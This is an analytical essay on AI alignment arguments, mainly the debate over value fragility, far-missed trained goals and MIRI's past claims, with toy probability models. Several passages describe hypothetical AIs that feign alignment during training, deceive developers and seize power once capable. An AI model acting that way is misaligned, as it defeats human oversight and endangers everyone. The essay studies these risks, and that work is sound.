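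In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) quotes the book's warning that an AI might act subservient while young and later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". For example, a system that had learned to enjoy completing requests might prefer an endless supply of easy artificial requests to difficult ones from real people.

Chapter 5 opens with a parable about birdlike aliens who care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests, which they regard as the correct number. They evolved this taste, and it feels as natural to them as the wrongness of murder feels to most humans. Few other species would fill their homes with prime numbers of stones if they could have whatever they liked. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think few powerful AIs built with anything like current methods would choose a future full of happy, free people.

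The comparison works only if an AI's values would be about as unrelated to human values as those aliens' values. Critics have reason to doubt that. Carlsmith observes that natural selection couldn't have made humans directly value genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, so it probably has some grasp of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before developers start turning it into an assistant, and later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith thinks this makes human concepts more likely to shape the AI's motives, though he grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

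People's use of contraception is only weak evidence that trained goals will fall far from the intended ones. People already had desires of their own by the time they learned about genetic fitness, so their indifference to it doesn't show what would have happened if they had understood the concept while those desires were forming. A language model can have the concept of the intended goal during training, but it also has concepts of flattery and of what a rater will approve, and training might attach its motives to those instead. This difference from human evolution makes a far miss less certain, but it doesn't make the intended goal a likely result.

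Unlike evolution, developers can also search for bad motives by deliberately putting a system in situations that would expose them. Carlsmith thinks such tests on early humans could have shown quite clearly that they didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake. In a discussion below a repost of Hanson's review, Vasco Grilo cited Maarten Boudry's comparison with dogs, most of which are meek and friendly because breeders select ruthlessly against those that attack people. Dog breeding is a better model than wild evolution for how companies choose which AIs to release. But no dog has become more capable than its breeder, so we can't learn from dogs whether this kind of friendliness would survive a large gain in power.

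Bensinger replies that the book discusses the differences between evolution and machine learning and doesn't rest its main case on the analogy. In his view, evolution illustrates the specific point that the link between a training target and what a much smarter mind ultimately wants is complicated and depends on accidents. He agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks these are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence as soon as possible.

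People also disagree about how unpredictable human tastes were. As Hanson paraphrases the book, it would have been very hard to foresee that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Falk Lieder, commenting on the repost, thinks it was foreseeable. Lieder argues that a creature with limited brainpower needs quick ways to detect useful things such as food, so it will check only a few features, imprecisely, and a new substance with the right features will fool it. If so, people should be able to predict similar failures in AI and prevent some of them. Erich Grunewald replied that this might work for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism. Grunewald's examples support the far-miss view better, because developers who could foresee how a motive would misfire could train against it.

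Hanson objects that the argument would also apply to human descendants, who will change through selection and training in ways that nobody alive can predict. If that were enough to make powerful creatures both worthless and deadly to weaker ones, people should fear their own distant descendants as much as they fear AI. He doubts that a mind's past training is no guide to what it will want later, and he suggests that people may have a long time to react to how AIs behave and reward what they like. A natural reply is that descendants start with human brains and parents, whereas an AI starts out much less like us. Hanson thinks a similar reply, that human desires are much less pliable than an AI's, overlooks how much culture can change what people want.

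### When new options arrive

Motives that lead to the same behaviour throughout training cause no trouble until a change in circumstances makes them lead to different behaviour. For humans, food technology and birth control were such changes. In MIRI's edition of the list, Yudkowsky argues that for an AI the change will be the move from conditions in which it can't do serious harm to conditions in which it can. Developers can't correct an AI after it has killed them, so they have to train it where mistakes are survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over to where they aren't.

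Giving AIs only modest jobs would keep this leap small. Yudkowsky rejects that solution because he expects somebody else to build a more dangerous system soon afterwards. He thinks a safe AI would have to do something drastic enough to prevent this, and nobody could let it practise such a task millions of times. Its abilities and its good behaviour would therefore both have to hold up in unfamiliar conditions.

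Greater intelligence is itself a change of conditions. It gives an AI more options for acting in the world, and perhaps new ways of thinking, so problems may appear for the first time or return after developers thought they had fixed them. One such problem is an AI that deliberately acts more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after the AI has started to deceive its developers. He offers the average timing only as a guess for someone with no other information.

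Bensinger makes a similar point with a story about a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but at some point the general will first become able to seize power, and his good conduct before then is not a reliable guide to what he will do afterwards. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and got him to stop wondering whether a coup would succeed, the ruler would need that change to last once the general had enough soldiers to succeed.

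A loyal general would reach the same point and carry on as before. The story shows that earlier tests might not distinguish him from a disloyal one, but it doesn't show that disloyalty is likely. The case for that depends on the far-miss claim that training produces a mess of drives with no real loyalty among them.

Carlsmith doubts that the leap has to be so large. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it riskier work. They could also keep training it on the job by checking a random sample of what it does. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check, a dangerous opportunity could look exactly like the cases it was trained on. He also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that an AI's motives will generalize imperfectly, which is far from showing that those motives will lead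 it to seize power. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they can still recognise a cat in most new photographs.

Bensinger thinks that companies rarely behave in ways that resemble careful schemes like these. He recalls that people spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, and then companies hurried to connect their strongest AIs to the internet. If he is right, the size of the leap depends as much on competition between companies as on the properties of neural networks. That makes the prediction of disaster more plausible for a race than for a slow project whose developers could stop.

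### Reflection and squiggles

A sufficiently capable AI could also examine its own drives and change them. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that even if a young AI had some human-like tendency in how it acquires preferences, they mostly wouldn't expect it to survive once the AI began reflecting and modifying itself. When its drives conflict, an AI has to decide which ones to keep, and it will use its existing drives to decide.

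In July 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described how a complicated set of motives might turn into a goal as simple as making squiggles. He presented this as a version of Yudkowsky's argument that made sense to him, but he did not endorse it or claim that Yudkowsky would.

Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence is largely the ability to discover and use patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can remember the cat and a few unusual details without storing every pixel. A scientific law similarly summarises many observations. Ngo infers that as agents become superintelligent, their representations, the internal descriptions they think with, will be under strong pressure to become highly compressed.

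He then asks which goals would have the shortest descriptions. His main candidates are goals that an agent can evaluate piece by piece and add up:

U(world) = u(part 1) + u(part 2) + … + u(part n).

An agent can count squiggles by checking each tiny region of space for one and adding up the results. It can't measure freedom or justice this way, because nobody could judge how much justice a few cubic nanometres contain. Ngo also expects simple goals to be broad in scope. An AI that wanted squiggles only in a particular room would need a definition of the room, including whether doorways and cupboards count, whereas one that wanted them everywhere it could ever reach would need only some physics to define that region. He describes these claims about simplicity as vague and speculative.

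If the pressure to compress applies to goals as well as beliefs, then increasingly intelligent AIs will drift toward maximizing something like squiggles. Training might not prevent this. An AI that started making squiggles would score badly, but an AI with almost any far-reaching goal might behave well during training to win people's trust and get what it wants later. Its behaviour would then depend very little on which goal it had, so training could replace a complicated goal with a simpler one without lowering the AI's score. On this account, even an AI that began with good goals could gradually lose them without changing how it acts.

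Ngo sees a human parallel in utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize welfare. Some utilitarians come to treat honesty, dignity and kindness as approximations to that single aim. Those who count only pleasure as welfare may end up wanting to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Hedonium looks rather like a squiggle to anyone who values other things. Readers pointed out that few philosophers hold this view, and that those who do may still listen to complex music and start families.

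The weak point is the step from beliefs to goals. A physicist who replaces Newton's theory with Einstein's will describe a bridge differently but can still want it to stay up. Several of Ngo's readers objected that a smarter mind would likewise translate its goal into its new picture of the world as faithfully as it could. Ngo replied that an AI has to represent its goals somehow, and that there may be no sharp line between wanting something and deeply believing it would be good. He said his own mind tries to simplify his moral goals in roughly the way it simplifies his beliefs.

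Others argued that intelligence tends to make goals more complex. A dog has more complicated goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a person has more complicated goals than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compact understanding of calculus than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems they couldn't understand.

An AI that compressed its goal losslessly, as software compresses a text file so that every word can be restored, would still have the same goal. To end up with squiggles, it would have to discard part of the goal. An AI deliberately revising itself would have reason not to do this, because the result would be worse by its standards at the time. That reason does not apply to a training process. Ngo's argument is therefore more convincing about what training might do to a deceptive AI than about what an AI would choose to do to itself. Even for training,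 the argument depends on the deception having already begun and on training favouring simpler goals.

Yudkowsky responded that his view doesn't depend on squiggles being small or simple. He expects an AI to make things that have no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective", and these might be giant mechanical clocks. He does think tiny objects are a natural guess. If each object of the right kind scores one point, an AI gets the most points from its resources by making each one as small as it can be and still count. He compared this to people buying cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars.

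Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly want small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before and guessed odds of 1 to 3, meaning that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He didn't think this was wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. If an order of magnitude means a factor of ten in the odds, one order gives a range of about 3% to 77%, and two orders give a range of about 0.3% to 97%.

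He also said it wouldn't shock him if an AI's goals were far more complicated than human ones. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution and human learning did, and a good fraction of them might survive reflection, though he thought this second step was much less likely than the first. Or the AI's first attempt at reflection might contain a lot of random detail that then became permanent. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore doesn't depend on Ngo's argument, which describes only one way a far miss could happen. Refuting that argument would weaken his view much less than evidence that trained goals usually keep something a broad-minded outsider would value.

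### Why a close miss came to seem unlikely

If this account of training is right, it would be very surprising to get a machine with every human value except a taste for novelty. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the 2025 book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis" because current technology is too poor to make such a close miss likely. Yudkowsky now expects an AI whose utility function has some terms that are roughly right on the training data, but whose highest values outside that data are far from where its developers hoped. He contrasts this with an AI that cares about love, happiness, consciousness and novelty but leaves out music and freedom.

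Suppose training gives an assistant something like a term for satisfied users in its goals. Among ordinary conversations, the term is highest when someone has received good help. Among all the things a superintelligence could build, it might be highest for an object that triggers the AI's internal test for satisfaction but that no human would recognise as a person. The same thing could have happened to every value the developers thought they had got right, rather than one value being missing and the rest intact.

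On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares use the endlessly repeated best day as an example of a near miss, but they also say they don't think it is a plausible outcome. They reason that engineers who could make a superintelligence care about everything good except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished the job. They keep the example because it shows how a creature that shares many human desires could still cause a catastrophe if it lacked a crucial one.

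Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers would have to enter every human value with exactly the right weight. An AI could in principle have a goal that refers to humanity and to what people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. The number of human values would then no longer be the main obstacle. Developers would still have to get that goal into a system that they had grown by training and didn't understand, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare current proposals for doing this to alchemy.

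Their reason for dismissing the near miss assumes that developers could bring an AI close to human values only through skill. But networks might absorb most human values from human writing, as Grace's comparison with learned faces suggests. Developers could then come close without understanding how they had done it, and they would have no special ability to hold the AI back while they corrected the remaining errors.

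## Whether the argument changed or only its emphasis

If a network can learn human values from human writing, nobody has to list what people want, a task that the stories about genies and enchanted brooms made look nearly hopeless. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares are no more optimistic than when they told those stories, and people have explained this in different ways. One explanation is that they replaced a failing argument with a new one and kept the conclusion. Another is that they always saw two problems, describing the right goal and getting a machine to pursue it. A third is that they saw both problems but talked mostly about describing goals, until the technology changed and the other problem looked worse.

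An argument from 2025 isn't false just because its authors made a different one in 2009. But if they kept the conclusion after losing the main argument for it, it's reasonable to ask what else they based it on.

### What Barnett claimed

The researcher Matthew Barnett made the best-known case that MIRI should have changed its mind. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, posted in October 2023, he argued that MIRI had presented specifying human values as a hard problem in its own right, and that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that March, made that problem look easier.

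Barnett did not claim that MIRI expected AIs to fail to understand human values, and he asked readers not to interpret the post that way. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding may be of no use to its makers. By "specification", Barnett means a function that people can consult for the value of any outcome, and that someone could in principle give a machine as its objective. He argued that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. GPT-4 also tended to do what users meant rather than what they had literally asked for. He didn't claim that it had solved the further problem of getting a machine to care about the specified objective. He expected GPT-4's successors to judge outcomes about as reliably as ordinary people, and offered to bet on it.

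Most of his evidence comes from MIRI's own writing. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable about programmers who misspecify a utility function. Arbital's page on value identification called the complexity of value a central difficulty. Another Arbital page described a hypothetical function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to that page, such a function would probably solve the whole problem, since a superintelligence could work out the facts for itself. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

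Barnett also relies on Soares's 2017 talk about the broom. Soares said the first difficulty was that the objective left out the other things Mickey cared about. He said most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and making sure the optimizer was correctly connected to the result. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI only ever worried about that connection.

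People often cite Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" as proof that caring was always the issue. Barnett thinks they misread it. Bensinger's AI does care about the utility function its programmers gave it, and maximizes exactly that function, but it doesn't care what they meant. If the programmers tell it to become friendly once it is clever enough, they still have to put "friendly" into code, because nothing in the machine will fill in their meaning for them.

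Barnett suspects that MIRI thought specification was hard partly because it expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, when it would be too late for that skill to help. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect language abilities like GPT-4's to arrive so early.

### The replies

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all replied under the post, and Barnett complained that all three had answered a claim he hadn't made. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He thinks that, in theory, accurate prediction is straightforward and shaping preferences is hard. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because developers have to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, where even a single bit of information would be hard to instil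 reliably. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, though they aren't the obstacle to building one.

Bensinger explained why beliefs should be easier to instil than preferences. Reality "bites back" when a mind has false beliefs, because a flaw in its reasoning about biology will probably hurt its reasoning about economics too. Being less moral needn't make it worse at either. Another reader objected that training can punish bad behaviour just as it punishes bad predictions. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose developers want it to fill the universe with diamond. If the AI really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamond will help, then training gives an AI with the intended goal no advantage over this one.

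Yudkowsky's reply assumes that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. One reader asked how anyone could know that. MIRI's distinction between predicting and preferring is clear enough as a concept, but it doesn't show which of the two a particular network is doing.

The discussion also covered how people could use a machine that gives good moral answers. One sceptic pointed out that a very short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Language models can do more than such a program, because they can judge an enormous number of cases, even while another system is training. Barnett suggested using one in roughly this way, to grade the actions of a more agentic AI. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working if somebody also solved inner alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo replied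 that if this meant giving an AI the intended objective so robustly that the AI kept it in very unfamiliar conditions, it sounded like basically the whole problem.

Much of this is a disagreement about how far good news on one problem should move an overall forecast. Suppose that a good outcome requires both an adequate specification and an AI that pursues it. If the chance of an adequate specification is 20%, and the chance that an AI would then pursue it is 5%, the chance of success is

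0.20 × 0.05 = 1%.

If language models raise the chance of an adequate specification to 90%, the chance of success rises to 4.5%. That is more than four times the earlier figure, but failure is still more than 95% likely. These invented numbers show how Barnett could be right that the news is important while MIRI is right to stay gloomy.

### Ordinary judgements or idealized ones

The two sides may also have meant different things by "human values". One reader of the exchange thought that Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value, whereas MIRI meant what people would value after much reflection. Yudkowsky calls the idealized version coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. GPT-4 can report ordinary judgements, as any ordinary person can, but working out the idealized ones might take new concepts and long moral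 arguments, and could be as hard as original scientific research.

A 2008 passage by Yudkowsky partly supports each side. He said the real problem was communication, because no training data could fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good". That makes specification central, as Barnett says. But Yudkowsky added that people hadn't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to settle them by argument, so a record of their current judgements wouldn't have been enough for him.

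Soares also wanted more than ordinary judgements. He thought that ordinary people can't directly name concepts that would be safe for a superintelligence to optimize, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the machine at a process for working out what is worth wanting. When Barnett pressed him for something the next generation of models wouldn't be able to do, Soares proposed training one only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He also warned against letting a superintelligence optimize whatever a language model's picture of a human would endorse, since subtle flaws in that picture could grow into large differences in the outcome.

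Barnett thought this standard was much higher than the one in MIRI's stories. The owner of the Outcome Pump wanted the wish to reflect their own judgements, and Mickey's broom didn't need superhuman ethics to avoid flooding the floor. Yudkowsky had also advised against starting with a sovereign AI, one that people trust to shape the whole future without human correction. He preferred a machine limited to particular tasks, which he thought might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". People would still have to convey to such a machine what counted as doing the task without terrible side effects, and GPT-4 was progress towards that.

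Bensinger didn't think that idealized values were the crux either. He guessed that making a superintelligence corrigible, so that it accepts correction and doesn't seize power, takes far less information than making it behave like a trustworthy human, and even less compared with giving it humanity's extrapolated wishes. He would be satisfied with an AI that built the equipment for emulating human brains and then shut itself down. The high standard is a good answer to Barnett if the AI is sovereign but a weak one if its job is limited, and it can't be MIRI's whole answer, since one of MIRI's own people doesn't rely on it.

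Barnett called value fragility a separate argument and thought it was plausibly still true after GPT-4, since an AI with every human value except an objection to murder could be catastrophic. He also accepted that a specification as good as human judgement might have strange bugs if something optimized it to the extreme. Another commenter argued that a language model's verdicts are still a proxy, and that its training may have taught it what people approve of rather than what is good. Barnett's argument makes it more plausible that developers can get close to human values, but it doesn't show that getting close would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

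The claim that human values are complex also remains part of the argument, but the inference from "complex" to "hard to describe to a machine" has weakened. One reader estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times bigger than the human genome, which Yudkowsky had treated as the source of human values. A system that size could represent those values even if they were very complicated. Complexity could still matter because an AI that picks up its values more or less at random is unlikely to pick up a complicated set. The values needn't be very complex for this to be true. If they take N bits to specify, a random string of N bits has a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of matching them. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million.

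### What the older texts contain

Replies from 2023 are people's accounts of what they used to think, and so is the preface that Yudkowsky added to his 2007 essay in May 2024. He complained there that people were using the essay to show that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that he would have used an AI as the example if that had been his point. He now describes the essay as being about the complexity of what an AI would have to want. This fits the original text reasonably well, since he wrote there that a genie must share the values behind a wish to grant it safely. But in the preface he rebuts a claim that Barnett had taken care not to make, and the essay is still a story about how hard it is to write down a wish.

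Texts from before GPT-4 are better evidence. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, contains the distinction that Yudkowsky later insisted on. It said that even if a system is clever enough to work out the intended goals, somebody must still build it to pursue them. It illustrated this with people's use of contraception, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in their 2025 book. Yet the agenda also described human intentions as so vague and dependent on context that writing them out in full is implausible even for simple tasks. It proposed having machines learn values from data, as they learn to recognise cats.

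Soares's 2016 paper is similar. Barnett quoted its sentence about extracting preferences. Soares replied by quoting the abstract, where he warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

A 2009 comment under *Value is Fragile* covers both problems in the phrase "big space, small target, poor aim". The comment is almost certainly Yudkowsky's, since the writer answers a reader on the essay's behalf. He compares his task to explaining why a randomly chosen lottery ticket won't win. Because the target is small, a ticket with just one wrong number loses. Most losing tickets have several wrong numbers, though, and poor aim is the reason to expect an AI's values to resemble those tickets. The essay's examples were about the small target, while the newer argument is mostly about poor aim.

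The paperclip maximizer is harder to use as evidence. The LessWrong wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer* entry traces the idea to a post by Yudkowsky on the extropians mailing list, and notes that many people pictured an AI whose owners had told it to make paperclips, which would be outer misalignment. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner failure, in which people give an AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them. The new name helps prevent this misreading, because nobody would assume that the owners had asked for squiggles.

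Bostrom's well-known 2003 version doesn't fit that account neatly. In it, well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the superintelligence turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In another 2009 comment under *Value is Fragile*, also apparently Yudkowsky's, a paperclip maximizer might emerge from a "self-improving code soup", or foolish humans might program one. So Yudkowsky did not later invent the version in which nobody asks for paperclips, but it wasn't the only version he had in mind.

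An exchange from 2006 shows more clearly that Yudkowsky was already worried about training. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) defended a chapter in which he had criticised Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should have a built-in ability to recognise expressions of human happiness, and that these should serve as their values. Yudkowsky's best-known objection to ideas of this kind is that such a machine might tile the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He told Hibbard that the problem applied generally to supervised learning, in which a machine learns from labelled examples, and to reinforcement. Hibbard retorted that Yudkowsky had offered only specific examples and no general demonstration.

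The machine in that scenario learns its goal from examples, not from a written description that leaves something out, and it ends up with a goal that has almost nothing to do with happiness. So three years before he published his essay about a mind without boredom, Yudkowsky was describing a far miss produced by training.

| Date | Statement | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Yudkowsky tells Hibbard that the problem is general to supervised learning and reinforcement | Goals that a machine learns |
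| 2007 | Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than a whole human morality is safe | What a goal must contain |
| 2009 | A comment, almost certainly Yudkowsky's, blames a big space, a small target and poor aim | Both problems |
| 2013 | Bensinger warns that an AI will keep the flawed utility function its programmers wrote | What a goal must contain |
| 2016 | Soares writes that extracting preferences is hard and that understanding them isn't enough | Both problems |
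| 2017 | MIRI's agenda and Soares's talk treat learning values and pursuing them as separate tasks | Both problems |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky argues that training on an exact target doesn't create a mind that aims at it | Getting an AI to pursue a goal |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky explains that the book doesn't press fragility, because a close miss is now unlikely | How far trained goals will miss |

### What the record supports

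The record doesn't support the claim that MIRI swapped one argument for another after GPT-4. Its staff had written years earlier that a machine could understand the intended goal and not pursue it. But they did drop part of their earlier case. In 2017 Soares counted learning the right objective among the most critical work. In 2023 Bensinger discussed a function like Barnett's, which people could consult and which matched ordinary judgements, and wrote that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered it an important part of the problem. The two statements are compatible if Soares had a much better function in mind. Even so, someone who read MIRI's public work in 2017 would have expected a machine with GPT-4's moral common sense to be bigger news than MIRI later said it was.

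There is good evidence that MIRI recognised both problems long before GPT-4, but less evidence that it gave them the same relative weight then as now. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have accepted his summary of their views as readily in 2016 as in 2023. He added that none of them had ever explained the central parts very clearly. Bensinger conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. Soares said he had generally used the fragility of values to introduce the outer problem because most audiences could grasp it first, though he thought most of the difficulty lay elsewhere. This explains why readers came away with the near-miss argument, and means they weren't careless to do so.

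The older texts also lack much of the newer account of how training goes wrong. The 2017 agenda warns that a system will not pursue the right goals unless someone deliberately builds it to. The claim that training will produce a tangle of drives unrelated to those goals goes further, and the 2006 exchange only sketches it.

A change of emphasis driven by technology fits the record best. In the same 2023 discussion, Yudkowsky called the arrival of AI through deep learning a huge update against success, because the networks are so opaque. He called the central role of language models a small update in favour, since people might make readable sentences an essential part of how a machine thinks. He gave little credit to the models' moral common sense, and wouldn't want to put a model's predictions of what people would say about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather instil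 something like corrigibility, which he thinks the training data don't contain because people don't have that value. Another reader answered that people do write about the idea, so a language model could learn what it means.

The move was also convenient for MIRI, because it shifted emphasis from the problem that language models had made easier to the one they had left open. But anyone who believed in both problems would have done the same. Critics could challenge Yudkowsky's estimate of the net effect on its own terms by showing that trained networks are less opaque than he thinks, or that their grasp of human concepts does shape their goals.

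## What fragility adds once goals are expected to miss widely

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay explained how an AI could share almost every human value and still ruin the future. Someone who expects training to produce goals with little connection to human values has less to explain, since few people need persuading that a universe of squiggles would be worthless. The argument for catastrophe might therefore work without fragility, depending on which step fragility supported and how sure anyone can be that goals will miss widely.

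### Two versions of the argument

Carlsmith reconstructs the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in four steps. He then gives a more general argument, which the book states less explicitly but which he thinks has been in the background of the field almost from the beginning. The two arguments differ only in how they describe the AI's motives.

| Step | Alien version | "Not exactly right" version |
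|---|---|---|
| Training | Anything like current techniques will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward | Anything like current techniques will give an AI motives that aren't exactly right |
| Value | What an AI with such drives most wants is a world that humans would find basically valueless | What an AI with such motives most wants is a world that humans would find basically valueless |
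| Power | A superintelligence with such drives could take over the world and optimize hard for what it wants | A superintelligence with such motives could do the same |
| Result | Building superintelligence this way leads to a basically valueless world | Building superintelligence this way leads to a basically valueless world |

An AI with alien drives has motives that aren't exactly right, but an AI can have slightly wrong motives without being alien, as with Thorstad's machine that overvalues green tea. The alien version of the argument therefore makes a stronger claim about training but a weaker one about value. Defenders of the "not exactly right" version have to show that any machine with a small error, including the green-tea machine, would most want a valueless world, which requires value fragility. The alien version needs only the weak value premise, which says that strongly optimizing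 a goal far from human values yields a future of little or no human value.

This is true only if "alien" means far from human values in content. Carlsmith uses "human-like" for motives built out of human concepts, and he notes that by this standard a machine that wanted paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have human-like motives. Its goal would still be a far miss. An AI might also have a strange concept that picked out nearly the same acts as the human concept of kindness. Its goal would then be a near miss despite its alien motives, and we would still need fragility to show that the world it most preferred was valueless. So evidence that a network thinks in unfamiliar ways doesn't establish that its goals are far from ours.

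### What the weak value premise assumes

The usual reason for accepting the weak value premise is that an AI pursuing almost any far-reaching goal would compete with people for matter and energy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that for any given target, if the AI has enough optimization power, the best solution is very unlikely to involve humans. He thinks past AIs didn't cause this problem because they weren't powerful enough for such solutions to be viable. This reasoning doesn't require the AI's goal to be close to ours. The book similarly argues, in a passage Hanson quotes, that an AI with alien goals would have more efficient ways to achieve them than helping people flourish.

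But a future without people could still have value if something else of value took their place. The premise is that nothing will. Hanson questions this. He paraphrases the book as saying that happy or joyous states of mind are rare, so any given training process is unlikely to produce them, and he replies that they seem likely to be common. If he is right, the AIs that replaced humanity might enjoy their existence, even if they spent it on projects that would mean nothing to us. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if people carefully crafted it to, but they don't expect this to happen by accident. Even if Hanson is right about machine minds, an AI that turned nearly all its matter into squiggles would have little left for minds of any kind, so his objection is stronger against a future with a large population of AIs than against one with a single maximizer.

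The premise also depends on who is judging the future. Carlsmith points out that concerns about fragility don't apply to value systems concerned mainly with avoiding certain things, such as suffering. Someone with those values might not object to a universe of squiggles if making them caused no suffering. The premise applies to people who also want good things to exist, as most people do.

The weak value premise avoids one awkward consequence of fragility. According to Carlsmith, the standard theoretical arguments for fragility also imply that slight psychological differences between two people, or between one person's younger and older selves, would lead to the same kind of divergence. Yet most of us would expect a future designed by a thoughtful friend to be worth living in, even though no friend has exactly our values. The weak value premise doesn't imply otherwise, because two people's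 values are rarely far apart on the scale that includes squiggles. Hanson's title, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, fits fragility much better than it fits the weak premise. His worry about our descendants still applies to the weak premise, but only to descendants whose values had changed enormously.

### How large the target is and how good the aim is

Yudkowsky's phrase about a small target and poor aim suggests a way to measure what fragility contributes. Suppose that every possible goal is a point on a flat surface, that a bullseye marks human values exactly, and that any goal within a distance r of the bullseye leads to a good future. Training aims at the bullseye, but its shots scatter around it in a normal distribution with the same spread, s, in both directions. The chance of a hit is then

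P(hit) = 1 − exp(−r² / 2s²).

Fragility is the claim that r is small. The prediction of a far miss is the claim that s is large.

| | Small target (r = 0.1) | Large target (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Good aim (s = 0.5) | 2% | 86% |
| Poor aim (s = 10) | 0.005% | 0.5% |

If training aims well, the outcome depends almost entirely on fragility. People who agree that s is 0.5 could disagree about whether to expect disaster or success purely because they disagree about the size of the target. If training aims poorly, a target ten times as wide makes a hit a hundred times as likely, but this only lowers the chance of failure from 99.995% to 99.5%. A pessimist who expected a far miss could therefore concede the whole debate about fragility and still expect failure.

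The table also shows why better training might not be enough. With the small target, reducing the spread from 10 to 0.5 raises the chance of a hit to only 2%. Someone who showed that current methods bring an AI's goals fairly close to ours would still need to show that this is close enough.

Two of the model's assumptions could mislead. The first is that the target has a sharp edge, so a goal either leads to a good future or doesn't. The second is that the shots scatter around the bullseye. If human raters consistently reward flattery, training may aim away from the bullseye, and more precise training would then only hit the wrong spot more reliably.

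The number of dimensions matters even more. Suppose that human values have twenty independent dimensions instead of two. With a spread of 0.5 in each and a target of radius 1, the chance of a hit falls from 86% to about 0.005%, because small errors in many dimensions add up to a large distance. The complexity of value can therefore cause a miss even when no single error is large. This result depends on the errors being independent. A network that had learned one general idea of what people care about might get most of the twenty right or wrong together, and it would then behave more like the two-dimensional model.

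### A hundred units and four goods

The target model takes the size of r as given. To see what might make it small, suppose that an AI has 100 units of resources, and that people care about four goods, such as happiness, friendship, knowledge and novelty. The AI divides its resources among these goods and squiggles. Let x₁ to x₄ be the amounts it spends on the goods. One way to score the result is by the geometric mean,

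G = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄)^(1/4),

which makes every good essential, since a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. Another is to add up the square roots,

S = √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + √x₄,

which lets more of one good make up for less of another, with diminishing returns. Both scores are highest when the AI spends 25 units on each good, which gives G = 25 and S = 20. The table expresses other choices as a share of that best result.

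| What the AI does with 100 units | Every good essential | Goods can replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 40 on one good and 20 on each of the others | 95% | 99% |
| Leaves out one good and divides everything equally among the other three | 0% | 87% |
| Spends everything on squiggles | 0% | 0% |
| Spends 1 on one good and 99 on squiggles | 0% | 5% |
| Spends 0.25 on each good and 99 on squiggles | 1% | 10% |

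The two ways of scoring differ most on the AI that leaves out one good, Yudkowsky's machine without boredom. Its future is either worthless or just somewhat worse than it could have been, depending on whether other goods can replace novelty. Both methods give the same score to the AI that makes only squiggles, so people who disagree about fragility can still accept the weak value premise, at least for an AI that gives human goods no weight. If the AI gives those goods a little weight, as in the last two rows, these people disagree again.

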